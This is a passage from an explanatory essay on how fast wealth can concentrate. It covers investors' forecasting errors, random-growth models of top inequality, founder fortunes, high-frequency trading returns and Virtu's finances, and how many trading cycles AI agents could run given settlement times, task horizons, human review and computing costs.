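per year. In an economy like Yan's, there is only one thing to be wrong about, which is how fast the economy grows. In the data that Easley and Yang use, average growth is 1.84% a year and the standard deviation is 3.79%. An error of 20% is then about 0.37 percentage points, and the formula gives a loss of 0.47% a year. At that rate an investor who starts with half the wealth takes about 230 years to fall to a quarter, which agrees with the "hundreds of years" that Easley and Yang attribute to Yan.

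When many assets have returns that don't move together, the investor makes a separate error about each one, and the losses add up. The next table uses the same size of error throughout.

| Independent errors | Log growth lost per year | Years to fall from half the wealth to a quarter | Years to fall 95% behind an accurate investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47% | 233 | 636 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 47 | 127 |
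| 25 | 11.8% | 9 | 25 |

Twenty-five independent errors of this size are enough to reproduce the speed that Fedyk and colleagues report. More errors speed up concentration for the same reason that, in an earlier result, the wealth of Kelly's gambler grows ten times as fast with ten simultaneous bets as with one. The accurate investor makes the good bets, and the mistaken investor takes the other side.

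The table is an illustration, not the model that Fedyk and colleagues use, and it assumes that investors can borrow without limit. Each error makes the mistaken investor's position wrong by about 2.6 times their wealth. With 25 such positions, any real lender would have intervened long before the 25 years were over. Borrowing limits slow the mistaken investor's losses and keep the accurate investor from taking full advantage of the errors.

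Ordinary investors can also protect themselves by buying a fund that holds every share in proportion to its market value, which avoids separate errors about 25 companies. They can still make one error, by holding too many or too few shares overall. The large loss in the calibration falls on people who act on their own estimates of many assets for 25 years without noticing that they are losing.

The errors count separately only if they are independent, just as copies of an agent don't count separately if they win and lose together. An investor who is too optimistic about every company because they are too optimistic about the economy has made only one mistake.

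Wealth does not move faster when investors trade every day instead of once a year, because daily trading splits the same bets into smaller pieces without adding new ones. Easley and Yang got the same results when they shortened the trading period and adjusted the economy's growth to match. In one day of a 250-day trading year, the error in the expected return and the variance are each 1/250 of their yearly values. By the formula, the daily loss is then 1/250 of the yearly loss, so 250 trading days produce the same total.

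Even the fast result implies less concentration among individuals than it seems to. Suppose accurate investors start with half of all wealth, spread over a million people, and the mistaken ones lose everything. Each accurate investor's share doubles, and then the edge disappears because there is nobody left to win from. For one investor to rise from a millionth of all wealth to a thousandth in this way, nearly everyone else would have to be wrong, in ways that no other accurate investor exploited first. Models of this kind describe how a type of investor takes over a market, which can happen while no individual holds a large share.

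### Why the very top moves slowly

In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) study how quickly the shape of the whole distribution can change, and so how quickly a few people can pull away from everyone else. They work mainly with incomes, but write that their criticism applies unchanged to the usual models of wealth.

Gabaix and colleagues try to explain the rise in US income inequality since the 1970s. In all the commonly used data series, the top 1% of earners' share of total income rose by at least five percentage points. Inequality also grew within the top 1%. In the data Gabaix and colleagues use, the richest tenth of that group received about 25% of its income in 1973 and about 46% in 2012. Some of the rise may reflect changes in reporting, since much of it came in 1987 and 1988, just after a tax reform cut the top rates and gave people reasons to report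 more income.

The standard explanation of such distributions is *random growth*. Each person's income grows by a random percentage each year, and the average and spread of these percentages are the same for rich and poor. People retire and newcomers replace them, which keeps the distribution from spreading out forever. After a long time, the top of the distribution follows a *power law*, in which the number of people above a given income falls by a fixed factor each time the income doubles. Gabaix and colleagues use η, which they call top inequality, to measure how slowly this number falls. η rises with faster average growth and larger random swings, and it falls when people retire sooner. The change in the top group's internal split corresponds to a rise in η from 0.39 to 0.66.

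If random swings in income suddenly become larger, the distribution begins to move towards a new, more unequal shape. Gabaix and colleagues prove that the distance still to go eventually shrinks by a constant proportion each year, called the rate of convergence, λ. The distance then halves every ln(2) ÷ λ years, or about 0.69 ÷ λ. When incomes have no lower limit, λ is the fraction of people who retire each year and does not depend on the size of the swings or the average growth rate. If a career lasts 30 years on average, one person in 30 retires each year, and the distance halves about every 21 years.

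Turnover has this role because people already in the distribution keep the incomes they built up under the old rules, as a manager does after 20 years of raises. The distribution loses its old shape only as these people retire and newcomers build their careers under the new rules.

A lower limit on income can make the distribution settle a little faster when individual incomes tend to drift down relative to the economy. If nobody retires, only this limit stops incomes from spreading out indefinitely. The rate is then σ² ÷ (8η²), where σ is now the standard deviation of yearly income growth, so a more unequal distribution settles more slowly. With a σ of about 16% and an η of 0.66, the half-life is 97 years.

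The 21-year half-life is also an average over everyone, and the half-life is longer at the top. Gabaix and colleagues measure this by giving more and more weight to high incomes. The half-life is around 40 years for average income, which depends heavily on the highest earners, and approaches 100 years for measures that put almost all their weight on the top.

A simplified case without luck shows where the delay comes from. Everyone starts at the same pay, and each person's income then grows at a constant rate, relative to the economy, until retirement, so the highest earners are the people who have worked longest. Now let the growth rate rise from 1.3% to 2.2% a year, values close to those that Gabaix and colleagues use in their example. People who start work after the change need about 105 years to reach ten times the starting pay. Until then, everyone above that level started work before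 the change. All their incomes are growing faster than before, so the top as a whole moves away from the rest, but the ratio between the richest and the less rich among them stays the same. The change travels up the distribution at 2.2% a year, and it needs another 105 years to reach a hundred times the starting pay.

(Few people work for 105 years. In the model a constant fraction retires each year, so a tiny number of very long careers supplies the highest incomes.)

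Gabaix and colleagues then tested the full model on the American data. Other economists had argued that incomes became more erratic, so they raised the variance of yearly income growth from 0.01 in 1973 to 0.025, which takes the standard deviation from 10% to about 16%. Their long-run formula implies that η would end up a little above 0.6, fairly close to the 0.66 observed in 2012, but the model approaches that level far too slowly. In the simulation, inequality within the top group hardly changes at first, and the simulated path falls far below the real one. Using wages alone instead of total income narrows the gap but does not close it.

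They also added sudden jumps in income to the model, since real incomes sometimes change a great deal in a year. This made the model more realistic, but it left the average speed unchanged and slowed the top even more, because a distribution with more extreme incomes takes longer to fill in.

The chance-driven concentration that Fargione and colleagues simulated would also be slow here. With their swings of 30% a year, the richest 1% went from 40% to 90% of all wealth in a century. With swings of 16%, that would take about 350 years.

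### Fast growers

Since ordinary random growth is too slow, Gabaix and colleagues drop the assumption that everybody draws income growth from the same distribution. In their *type dependence* model, some people, such as entrepreneurs with a successful product, belong to a group whose incomes grow much faster for a while. Each year some members leave the group and new ones join.

People leave the fast group when they retire or when their run of rapid growth ends. If runs last ten years on average (a figure chosen here for illustration) and careers last 30, about 13% leave each year, and the half-life of the group's own distribution is around five years instead of 21. A person whose income outgrows the economy by 30% a year also reaches ten times the starting level in about nine years, against 105 in the simplified case above. A change that affects the fast group, such as more people joining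 it or faster growth within it, therefore reaches the top of the distribution within a decade or so.

This also gives a more believable picture of who is at the top. Under ordinary random growth, reaching the top takes so long that a person's position depends mostly on age. The economist Erzo Luttmer noticed the same problem with companies. If firms' growth rates do not depend on their size and do not differ persistently between firms, the largest firms should be very old. Gabaix and colleagues quote his summary, "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms" (Gibrat's law is the assumption that growth is independent of size). The largest firms are actually much younger, so some firms must grow unusually fast for years at a time.

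Gabaix and colleagues also describe *scale dependence*, in which a change in the economy raises high incomes by a larger percentage than low ones. For example, employers might start to pay managers more for a given difference in ability. Suppose someone who earned ten times the starting pay now earns 12.6 times the starting pay, and someone who earned 100 times now earns 158 times. Inequality has risen although everyone has kept the same rank, and in the model this transition can be infinitely fast. The nearest equivalent in wealth is a rise in the value of assets that only the rich own.

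Both mechanisms differ from the ordinary compounding of a 1% advantage. In the case of types, the edge is large and temporary, and in the case of scale, the rich gain from a change in prices.

### Where new fortunes come from

In *Rapid dynamics of top wealth shares and self-made fortunes*, Atkeson and Irie (2022) examine the role of family firms in both quick changes in the share of wealth held by the richest and the rise of self-made fortunes. Family firms are a plausible cause because their owners keep most of their wealth in one business, so it rises and falls much more than the wealth of someone with a spread of investments.

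Larger yearly swings make extreme gains far more common. Among people whose wealth typically grows at the same rate as the total, about one in seven billion would rise a thousandfold relative to the total in 30 years by luck alone if their yearly swings had a standard deviation of 20%. At 30% it would be one in 76,000, and at 40% one in 1,240. A country in which many people put everything into their own companies will therefore produce some very large new fortunes within a generation, while one in which the same people hold diversified funds will produce almost none, even if the average return is just as high.

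The typical owner does badly, like the families in the earlier simulation who held a single stock. But the failures are hard to see, so the surviving fortunes make it look as if owners of such businesses have a large edge, when many had only an unusually wide range of possible outcomes.

A broad group can gain share much more easily than a fixed set of people because new members join it. For the richest 1% to go from 25% to 35% of all wealth in 30 years, its holdings have to outgrow everyone else's by 1.6% a year. If its members stayed the same, they would need that edge after spending, tax and division, which means a return of around 12%, based on the table above. But when somebody's company goes from nothing to $10 billion, the top group's share rises even if the people already in it have only kept pace.

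New fortunes that grow quickly also speed up turnover among the richest. Suppose that newcomers raise the cutoff for a list of the richest few hundred people by 7% a year, and that an established fortune grows by 4% a year after spending and tax. A family with twice the cutoff will drop off the list in about 24 years, even though its wealth will have grown to more than two and a half times its starting level. If the cutoff grew by only 4% a year, the family would stay on the list indefinitely.

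The fastest fortunes depend on outside money and on a change in what people expect, and neither appears in the compounding formula. Peterka assumed that a new technology has to grow out of its own earnings, but a startup can grow on investors' money. Say a founder owns all of a company worth $1 million, and each of five funding rounds cuts the founder's stake by a fifth, leaving 33%. If the company is worth $10 billion after ten years, the founder has about $3.3 billion, a gain of roughly 125% a year. The founder could not have financed that growth from profits, and the company may not have made any.

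Much of the $10 billion is the price buyers put on profits they expect later. If investors come to believe that a company will earn $500 million a year, and they pay 20 times earnings for it, it is worth $10 billion on the day they change their minds, without any cycle taking place. A founder in a fashionable industry, such as AI in 2025 and 2026, can therefore acquire in a couple of years a share of total wealth that a family with a 3% edge would need two centuries to acquire.

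Such a gain is hard to repeat. A company that grew from $1 million to $10 billion in ten years would be worth $100 trillion if it did the same again, a fifth of the assumed total for the whole world. So growth has to slow down, and the founder leaves what Gabaix and colleagues call the fast group. The fortune then grows at about the rate of the market it is in, or shrinks when buyers change their minds again.

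## How the length of a cycle sets calendar time

Family fortunes compound roughly once a year, which is one reason a small edge takes centuries to build one. With *N* cycles to complete at a cycle rate of *f*, the time to concentration in years is

*T* = *N* ÷ *f*

Going from 0.01% of a market to half of it takes 926 cycles with an edge of 1% and 9,215 with an edge of 0.1%.

| One cycle every | Time for 926 cycles (edge of 1%) | Time for 9,215 cycles (edge of 0.1%) |
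|---|---|---|
| Generation (30 years) | 27,800 years | 276,000 years |
| Year | 926 years | 9,215 years |
| Month | 77 years | 768 years |
| Day | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Hour | 39 days | 384 days |
| Minute | 15 hours | 6.4 days |

The bottom rows are suspect. An agent that gains 1% an hour on its rivals multiplies its lead by 1.27 every day and by about 1,300 every 30 days. If the rivals didn't grow, $10,000 would become $13 million in a month, and no business grows like that for long. The table uses the same gain for an hourly cycle as for a yearly one, and whether that is realistic depends on where the gain comes from.

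### Which edges survive faster cycles

Faster cycles barely help an agent that earns its return by owning things. Rent, interest and most of the return on shares build up with time, so daily cycles only split the year's gain into smaller pieces, as they did for the investors in the previous section. An investor whose assets earn 1% a year more than everyone else's takes 926 years to go from 0.01% of the market to half of it with yearly cycles, and 921 years with daily ones. The five-year difference comes from reinvesting slightly sooner.

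A dealer who buys at $99.95 and sells at $100.05 earns the difference, called the *spread*, whether the two trades are a minute or a month apart. Trading faster therefore earns more in a given time, but only if others are willing to trade. Suppose a niche offers 50 deals a day, each worth an edge of 0.1% to the agent that gets it. An agent that handles one deal a day needs 25 years to go from 0.01% of the market to half, and one that handles all 50 needs 184 days. An agent that could handle 50,000 a day would also need 184 days, because the niche offers only 50. It would take longer if the deals didn't grow along with the agent's capital.

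A trading business earns its margin each time its working capital goes out and comes back, so its yearly return is roughly that margin times the number of rounds in a year. For example, the owner of a shop that imports bicycle parts might spend a day choosing an order. The goods then take 14 days to arrive and an average of 30 days to sell, and customers take another 15 days to pay. Each round takes 60 days, so the shop completes about six a year. If it clears 2% per round after all costs and reinvests the profit, its capital grows by about 12.6% a year.

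Suppose the shop learns to sell its stock in 22 days instead of 30. It then completes seven rounds a year and grows by 14.9%. Its edge over a rival still on six rounds is 2% a year, equal to the margin on the extra round. At that rate, it would need 465 years to go from 0.01% of its market to half.

Selling faster can also reduce the margin. If the shop sold faster by cutting prices, and its margin fell below about 1.7%, it would grow more slowly on seven rounds than it had on six. With seven rounds, it also has to find customers for about $420,000 of stock a year instead of $360,000, and for more each year as its capital grows, though the town's demand for bicycle parts is limited.

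### The slowest step

If a cycle takes one hour of deciding and 24 hours of settlement (the time until the money and goods have changed hands), an agent that decides 100 times faster shortens it by about 4%, from 25 hours to 24.01. Deciding instantly would save hardly any more. In general, if one part of a cycle takes time *D* and can be sped up, and the rest takes time *S* and cannot, speeding up the first part can raise the cycle rate by a factor of at most (*D* + *S*) ÷ *S*, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

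In the bicycle shop, software that chose the order in a minute would save one day in 60 and add about 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Getting customers to pay on delivery would save 15 days, but that would be harder to achieve with the software.

An agent whose deals take 60 days can split its capital into 60 parts and send one out every day, so that it always has a deal in progress. Each dollar still comes back only six times a year. Compounding depends on how long the money takes to come back, and even thousands of decisions a day don't necessarily shorten that time.

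Using other people's money can shorten the cycle. If the shop's supplier waits 30 days for payment, the shop's own capital is tied up for only half of each cycle and can support about twice as much business. Fast traders on stock exchanges get a similar benefit. Shares take a day or more to settle, but a firm that buys and sells the same shares within a day usually settles only the difference, so it can reuse its capital many times before settlement.

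### What each cycle costs

Suppose an agent gains 0.10% on its rivals per cycle before costs, but pays 0.09% in fees and computing that they do not. Its net edge is 0.01%, so it needs about 92,100 cycles to go from 0.01% to half the market, instead of 9,215 without those costs. At one cycle a day, that is 252 years instead of 25.

When costs take most of the gain, a small change in them can matter as much as a large change in speed. If the agent's costs fell from 0.09% to 0.08%, the wait would halve, just as it would if the cycle rate doubled. If they rose to 0.10%, the agent would never reach a large share.

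Costs also set a cycle rate beyond which speed loses money. If all the opportunities open to an agent are worth a gross gain of *G* a year, and each cycle costs *c*, the agent breaks even at

*f* = *G* ÷ *c*

cycles a year. With 100 opportunities a year worth 0.10% each, *G* is 10%, and at a cost of 0.09% the break-even rate is 111 cycles a year. The agent does best at 100, where it nets 1%, and the next 11 cycles use up the entire profit because they cost money and find nothing. The formula also covers gains that build up with time. An investor with an advantage of 2% a year who pays 0.01% for each round of trading breaks even at 200 rounds a year, so trading every working day would turn a good forecast into a loss.

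Fixed costs, such as a data feed or a lease on computers, also set a minimum number of cycles a year. If they come to 0.5% of the first agent's capital a year, it needs 50 cycles to cover them. It makes money only between 50 and about 105 cycles a year, and its best result is 0.5%.

### Traders who hold a position for less than a minute

High-frequency trading firms buy and sell securities by computer, often within seconds, and repeat a tiny gain as many times as they can. No other business has operated for so long with cycles so close to the shortest in the calendar table.

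In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency trading firms in the Swedish regulator's records of every trade in the shares of 25 large Swedish companies from 2010 to 2014. The median firm held a position for about 55 seconds and earned 56.5 kronor on each million it traded, or roughly 0.006%.

If that firm had gone straight from one position to the next, it could have completed about 550 in a trading day. But the median figures put its daily trading at only about 5.6 times its largest position that day, counting purchases and sales separately, so its capital was idle for most of the day. Multiplying 5.6 by 0.00565% gives 0.03% a day, or about 8% a year. This is rough, since it combines medians of separate measures, but Baron and colleagues' direct estimate is close: the median firm's yearly revenue was 9% of the largest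 position it held in the five years. That is before costs, and an ordinary share fund might do as well.

One firm in ten lost 9% a year or more, and one in ten earned 89% or more. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) estimated in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, an earlier study of a single American futures contract, that the median firm earned 22% a year after allowing for market risk.

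Much of the difference came from how fast a firm was relative to others. Baron and colleagues measured how quickly each firm sent a new order after somebody traded against one of its standing orders. A firm outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day. A firm among the five fastest earned about 15,500 more, and the single fastest earned another 24,600, for a total nearly five times that of a firm outside the top five. The fastest firms got to more of the available trades but did not earn more per krona traded.

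A firm's skill might explain both its speed and its revenue, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection. Firms that moved up in the speed ranking gained more revenue than firms that moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, and Baron and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

Over the five years, the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 millionths of a second to about 10. Trading volume per firm rose, but revenue per million traded fell enough to keep revenue per firm flat. In the terms used here, *f* rose, *e* fell, and their product did not change.

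Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found the same pattern in the United States. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index moves, the price of a fund that tracks the index should move too, and a trader can profit from the brief gap between them. According to a Richmond Fed summary of their work, the median gap shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the gaps remained as profitable as before. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold an auction every tenth of a second, which would remove most of the reward for being slightly faster than a rival.

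### How large the prize is

Such races are hard to count because trade records show who won but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) counted them in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* using every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including orders that arrived too late. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had about one race a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

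NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary of the study, reports 71,000 races a day for the 350 largest companies. At £2 each, they are worth about £36 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

The $5 billion is 0.001% of the world's capital, using the earlier round figure of $500 trillion. A trader that won every race in the world and then earned ordinary returns on the winnings would need about a thousand years to add one percentage point to its share. More speed would not help a trader that already won every race. These firms have other sources of income, but those also depend on how much other people want to trade.

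The Swedish data show fairly directly that winnings of this kind do not compound. Firms that did well in one month tended to do well in the next, so the leaders had a lasting edge. Newcomers were slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. If the leaders had restaked their gains at a constant edge, the industry should have become steadily more concentrated. A firm with 30% of the business and a 1% edge per trading day would have had more than 99.99% of the business by the end of the five years.

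Baron and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares, which is 1 if one firm has everything and about 0.06 if 16 firms have equal shares. The index stayed between 0.275 and 0.354 for revenue, with no trend, and fell slightly for trading volume. A few firms held most of the business throughout, and none took over the rest.

This goes against Blume and Easley's expectation that shifts in wealth drive fast financial markets. In their model, traders can stake all their wealth on every event, however rich they become, but a high-frequency trader that doubles its capital still finds the same number of stale prices to trade on.

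### What speed does buy

Faster cycles do make profits much more regular. Aquilina and colleagues quote the head of Virtu Financial, a large American high-frequency trading firm, as indicating that about 51–52% of its trades were profitable, and a former co-head of Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm, as giving a figure of 50.75% for that firm. These edges are about as small as the edge of Kelly's gambler with the unreliable wire. Yet before Virtu sold shares to the public, it told investors that it had lost money on only one day out of 1,238.

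The two claims are consistent if Virtu made enough trades. About 11,000 trades a day would produce one losing day in 1,238, assuming a 51.5% chance of winning each trade, wins and losses of equal size, and no correlation between trades. If one day's trades were spread over ten years instead, there would be a good chance of a losing month.

The firms still made a profit after paying for speed. Baron and colleagues compiled the public accounts of five high-frequency traders and found that the firms kept between 27% and 65% of their revenue after trading costs. Fees and other charges that rise with each trade made up roughly 40–80% of those costs. In 2014, Virtu spent 34% of its trading revenue on brokerage, exchange and clearing fees, and about 15% on communications, data and equipment. Fixed costs were not noticeably heavier for the firms that earned more. However, the sample favours successful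 firms because only firms of some size publish accounts, so it would miss a firm that bought a fast connection, kept losing races to faster rivals and closed down.

### High returns on a small amount of capital

Virtu Financial's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives trading income of $2.1 billion, or $8.6 million per trading day, and a return on invested capital of 100%. That return is trading income, not profit, divided by capital. The company's preferred measure of earnings, which leaves out interest, tax and depreciation, was 65% of trading income. The return is still very high, and at first sight it looks like the kind of compounding that the calendar table describes.

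It would be one only if Virtu could reinvest its profits at the same rate. In 2014, its trading revenue was 135% of its shareholders' equity and its trading profit margin was 40%, a pre-tax return on equity of about 54%. Reinvested at 54% a year for 11 years, its equity would have grown about 115-fold by 2025. With the same ratio of revenue to equity, its trading revenue would have been about $79 billion a year, nearly 16 times Aquilina and colleagues' estimate for all speed races in the world's stock markets combined.

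Actual growth was much slower. Virtu bought KCG, a larger rival, in 2017. In 2014, the two companies together had about $1.3 billion of trading revenue after fees and interest. The merged company, which also includes ITG, another firm Virtu bought, had $2.1 billion in 2025 on a similar but not identical measure. Even with ITG, revenue grew less than 5% a year.

The supply of profitable trades, rather than any imposed cap, limited Virtu's size, so the company returned money to its shareholders. By the end of 2024 it had spent $1.3 billion buying back its own shares, and it was also paying a regular dividend. Its returns stayed high largely because its capital stayed small. Compounding the 100% return would have wrongly predicted that Virtu would own much of the stock market.

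In 2025, however, Virtu's invested capital rose by $625 million while its quarterly dividend stayed at $0.24 a share, according to Quartr's *Virtu Financial (VIRT) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Since trading income equalled average invested capital, that capital must have grown by about a third, from roughly $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion. Virtu's stated priorities for 2026 include strengthening its capital base and expanding into new markets, as a firm would if it thought it had found more trades to make. Quartr attributes part of the strong final quarter to favourable conditions, so the 100% return may be partly due to a good year. If the extra capital earns much less than the old, Virtu will have reached the same limit again at a larger size.

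## How many cycles a year AI agents can run

An AI agent can complete more cycles a year than a person because it can work more hours and may finish each task sooner. Its owner can also run many copies at once, and a busy set of copies can look like one very fast agent. But running more copies doesn't bring the money back any faster, so it affects compounding differently from shortening the cycle.

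### Hours, speed and copies

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so an agent that never stops has 4.4 times as many working hours. Suppose a cycle takes a person eight hours of work, which allows 250 cycles a year. An agent that does the same work ten times faster needs 48 minutes per cycle and could complete 10,950 a year by running day and night. If its owner runs ten copies and pools their winnings after each cycle, the number of cycles stays the same, but each one contains ten bets. This makes the results steadier as long as the copies don't all make the same mistakes.

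A day's wait for payment in every cycle would cut the 10,950 rounds to 353.

The largest documented deployments run many copies of an agent. In September 2026, Anthropic said about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Hours of use are more modest so far. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is about 1,000 hours a year, half of a full-time job.

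Running agents in parallel complicates any measure of speed based on the time each task takes. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, and OpenAI describes its own researchers working the same way. A developer who runs eight agents side by side and finishes eight tasks in a day may look eight times faster, even if each task took all day.

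The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that combines all these effects. Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, and in 800 cumulative hours they recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. If all nine agents ran throughout, each worked for about 89 hours, or less than four days without a break. The two people probably worked about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total, so the result doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work achieves more than an hour of a person's.

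Speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that this makes a researcher more than twice as productive overall, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. He says others at METR disagree, and that his mathematics was checked by Claude but not by another person. By Amdahl's law, if coding took 57% of a researcher's time and became eight times faster while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would go about twice as fast.

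### How long agents work without help

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each test task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

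According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The task set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Once agents succeed at most of the tasks, the results depend more on how researchers analyse them. In March METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

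The 16 hours are the time a person would need, and an agent might finish such a task in one hour or in thirty. The agent also fails half the time on tasks of that length. If a business needed ten such tasks in a row to succeed, the chance would be about one in a thousand, or about one in nine if the agent had an 80% success rate.

The figure also comes mostly from software and research tasks. METR notes that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Dividing 16 hours by those factors gives 10 to 24 minutes. This matters for trade because many suppliers still take orders through websites built for people. METR puts one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

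*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that existing models could already work alone for longer than users let them.

An agent that compounds its gains may not need a long task horizon, because each cycle can be a short task, but it does need to avoid expensive mistakes over many cycles. Suppose an agent has an edge of 0.1% per cycle and occasionally makes an error that loses a tenth of its capital. One such error every 1,000 cycles reduces the edge by about a tenth, and one every 105 cycles cancels it. At one cycle an hour, the agent must average more than four days between such errors to grow. METR's tests measure whether an agent completes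 a task, so they give little evidence of how often it would make such a mistake.

### Waiting for money, markets and goods

Payment companies and AI firms are building ways for agents to pay. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to handle payments that agents start. A mandate can show that an agent has permission to spend, but how quickly the money arrives still depends on the underlying payment system.

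Card networks approve a payment in seconds, but the seller usually receives the money one to three business days later, and the buyer can dispute the charge for months. Ordinary bank transfers often arrive on the next business day. Instant systems, such as FedNow in the United States and instant euro transfers in Europe, deliver money within seconds at any hour. Many transfers of *stablecoins* are also this fast. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed the x402 system so that a program can pay for a single web request in stablecoins. An agent can therefore avoid waiting for payment if the other side accepts an instant method.

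Stocks are slower. American stock trades settle one business day later, and the main sessions of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq last six and a half hours on about 250 days a year, or roughly 1,600 hours. An office worker works about 2,000, so an agent that trades only in these sessions gains nothing from being able to run around the clock. In 2025 Nasdaq announced a plan to trade 24 hours a day on weekdays, which would come to about 6,200 hours a year. Cryptocurrency markets never close, but longer hours in any market help an agent only if they bring new trades.

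Goods take even longer. Even in Project Deal, The Decoder notes, people had to step back in to swap the physical items. The next table assumes that a cycle consists only of the waiting step shown and that the agent has an edge of 0.1%. At that edge, it needs 9,215 cycles to go from 0.01% of a market to half.

| What each cycle waits for | Assumed wait | Most cycles a year | Time for 9,215 cycles |
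|---|---|---|---|
| Card payout | 2 business days | 125 | 74 years |
| Ordinary bank transfer or share settlement | 1 business day | 250 | 37 years |
| Instant bank transfer or stablecoin | 10 seconds | 3.2 million | 26 hours |
| Parcel delivery | 3 days | 122 | 76 years |
| Sea freight between continents | 35 days | 10 | 880 years |

Credit and netting can shorten the wait for money, as they do for fast traders, but not the time it takes to ship goods. A seller might still win more business by delivering faster than its rivals. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how AI models choose among sellers on Amazon. The models picked the faster seller 53.9% of the time without special instructions and 69.3% when the prompt told them to value delivery time, so faster delivery seems to matter mostly when the customer asks for it.

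### Waiting for approval

Many owners want a person to approve what an agent does. Reid and colleagues explain that the *harness*, the software that turns a model's output into actions, can include checkpoints where the agent needs approval. They consider software development unusual among agents' uses because programs can check the output automatically and errors show up quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to check the work.

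Even in software, human work is becoming the slowest step. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers now write code so quickly with Claude that human review has become the bottleneck.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can approve 60,000 in a working year. That is enough for a hundred agents to complete 600 cycles each, but it would allow 30,000 copies of an agent only two cycles each. If those copies each made one decision an hour, day and night, the owner would need about 4,400 reviewers. Checking a random 1% of decisions would take 44 reviewers, but most mistakes would get through.

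In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of economic growth around this problem. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check widens. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition makes it rational for a firm to use unchecked agents, because the firm gets the benefit while others share the risk. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both AIs may miss the same errors.

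If they are right, approval will limit the cycle rate less and less as owners stop asking for it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* already reports a small sign of this, that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do. But an unchecked agent might run more cycles with a smaller edge. Removing a two-minute review does not help if the reviewer was preventing occasional errors that each lose a tenth of the capital.

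### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Anthropic's nine research agents used roughly $18,000 of computing over a combined 800 hours, or about $22.50 per agent per hour. At that rate, running one agent nonstop for a year would cost about $197,000.

An agent that completes one cycle an hour and gains 0.1% per cycle before costs would need $22,500 of capital to pay for itself. To keep nine tenths of the gain, it would need $225,000. If that capital is 0.01% of its market, the market is worth $2.25 billion. In a smaller market, the agent would have to start with a larger share, gain more per cycle or run more cheaply. If it completed one cycle a minute at the same hourly price, it would need only $3,750 to keep nine tenths of the gain, provided that it found a new opportunity worth 0.1% every minute.

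These figures are probably too high for most commerce, since research agents run experiments in addition to reading and writing text. An agent that exchanges a few messages about a used bicycle costs much less to run.

Faster responses can cost extra. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models a single seller of AI computing whose customers differ in how much they mind waiting. In the model, an answer's value depends on the time left before the customer's deadline, raised to a power γ that measures the customer's impatience. If the deadline is ten seconds away, cutting the response time from five seconds to one leaves nine seconds instead of five. The answer is then worth 80% more to a customer whose γ is 1, but only 6% more to one whose γ is 0.1. A seller who knows this can charge impatient customers more, and would then keep part of what those customers gain from speed.

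### When the first reply wins the business

Speed can also increase the edge by winning customers from slower rivals. The clearest evidence comes from *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where AI agents trade, built by Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft. Some agents shop for customers, who want a particular meal or a home repair, and others represent restaurants and contractors. A shopping agent can search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. Its instructions are to find the lowest price from a business that meets all the customer's requirements. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

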